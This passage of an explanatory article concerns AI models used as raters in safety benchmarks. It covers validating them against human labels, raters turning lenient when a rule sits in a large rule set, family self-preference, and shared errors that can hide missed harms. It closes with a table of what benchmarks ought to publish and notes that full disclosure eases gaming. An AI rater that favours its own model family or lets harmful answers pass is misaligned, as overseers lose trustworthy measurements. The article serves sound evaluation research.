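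The first two parts are sound, though kappa alone doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity that a correction needs. Giving each rater one criterion also has some support, because Yang and colleagues found that scoring aspects separately reduced self-preference. The weakest advice is that agreement between models can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review. Models from different developers share many errors, so two raters can agree while both get worse.

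Another Google page, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends revising an AI rater's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing it on new inputs. The new inputs are needed because error rates measured on the labels used to revise the prompt will look too low.

### What a benchmark should publish about its raters

Fiedler's checklist for reporting results includes the correction method, the rater's error rates and what the confidence intervals cover. Readers also need details of the rater itself, as other studies show. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found that raters were more lenient about a rule when it appeared in a larger set of rules. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that an answer encouraging a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin broke a rule on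 regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the answer against the whole rule set that included it.

Results on the same test can also change from one day to the next, by 10–15% according to Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance*. Scale AI was promoting its own solution, but the finding is easy to check if a benchmark publishes its run dates.

A rater's performance on another benchmark is a poor substitute for this information. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 raters on one benchmark and 20th on another.

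| What to publish | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The rater's exact version, settings and run dates | Score changes caused by the rater and not the tested model |
| The full prompt and rules | Leniency caused by checking many rules at once |
| Any family link between a rater and a tested model | Points gained from shared errors or family preference |
| How evaluators chose the human-labelled cases, and whether they also used them to tune the rater | Error rates that look too low |
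| Counts of correct and incorrect flags and passes for each tested model | Missed harms hidden by high agreement, and error rates that differ between models |
| Raw and corrected scores, with the method and margins of error | A correction that creates or reverses a gap |
| Every human label, not just the majority | Cases with more than one defensible label |
| The accuracy of a panel's combined labels, and how often its members err together | A large panel with few independent votes |

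Publishing everything would make some benchmarks easier to game, which is why MLCommons keeps its panel secret. But benchmark developers can publish error counts and the sampling method without revealing the prompt, and can say whether any rater is related to a tested model without naming the rater. They could release the remaining details when they retire that version of the test.
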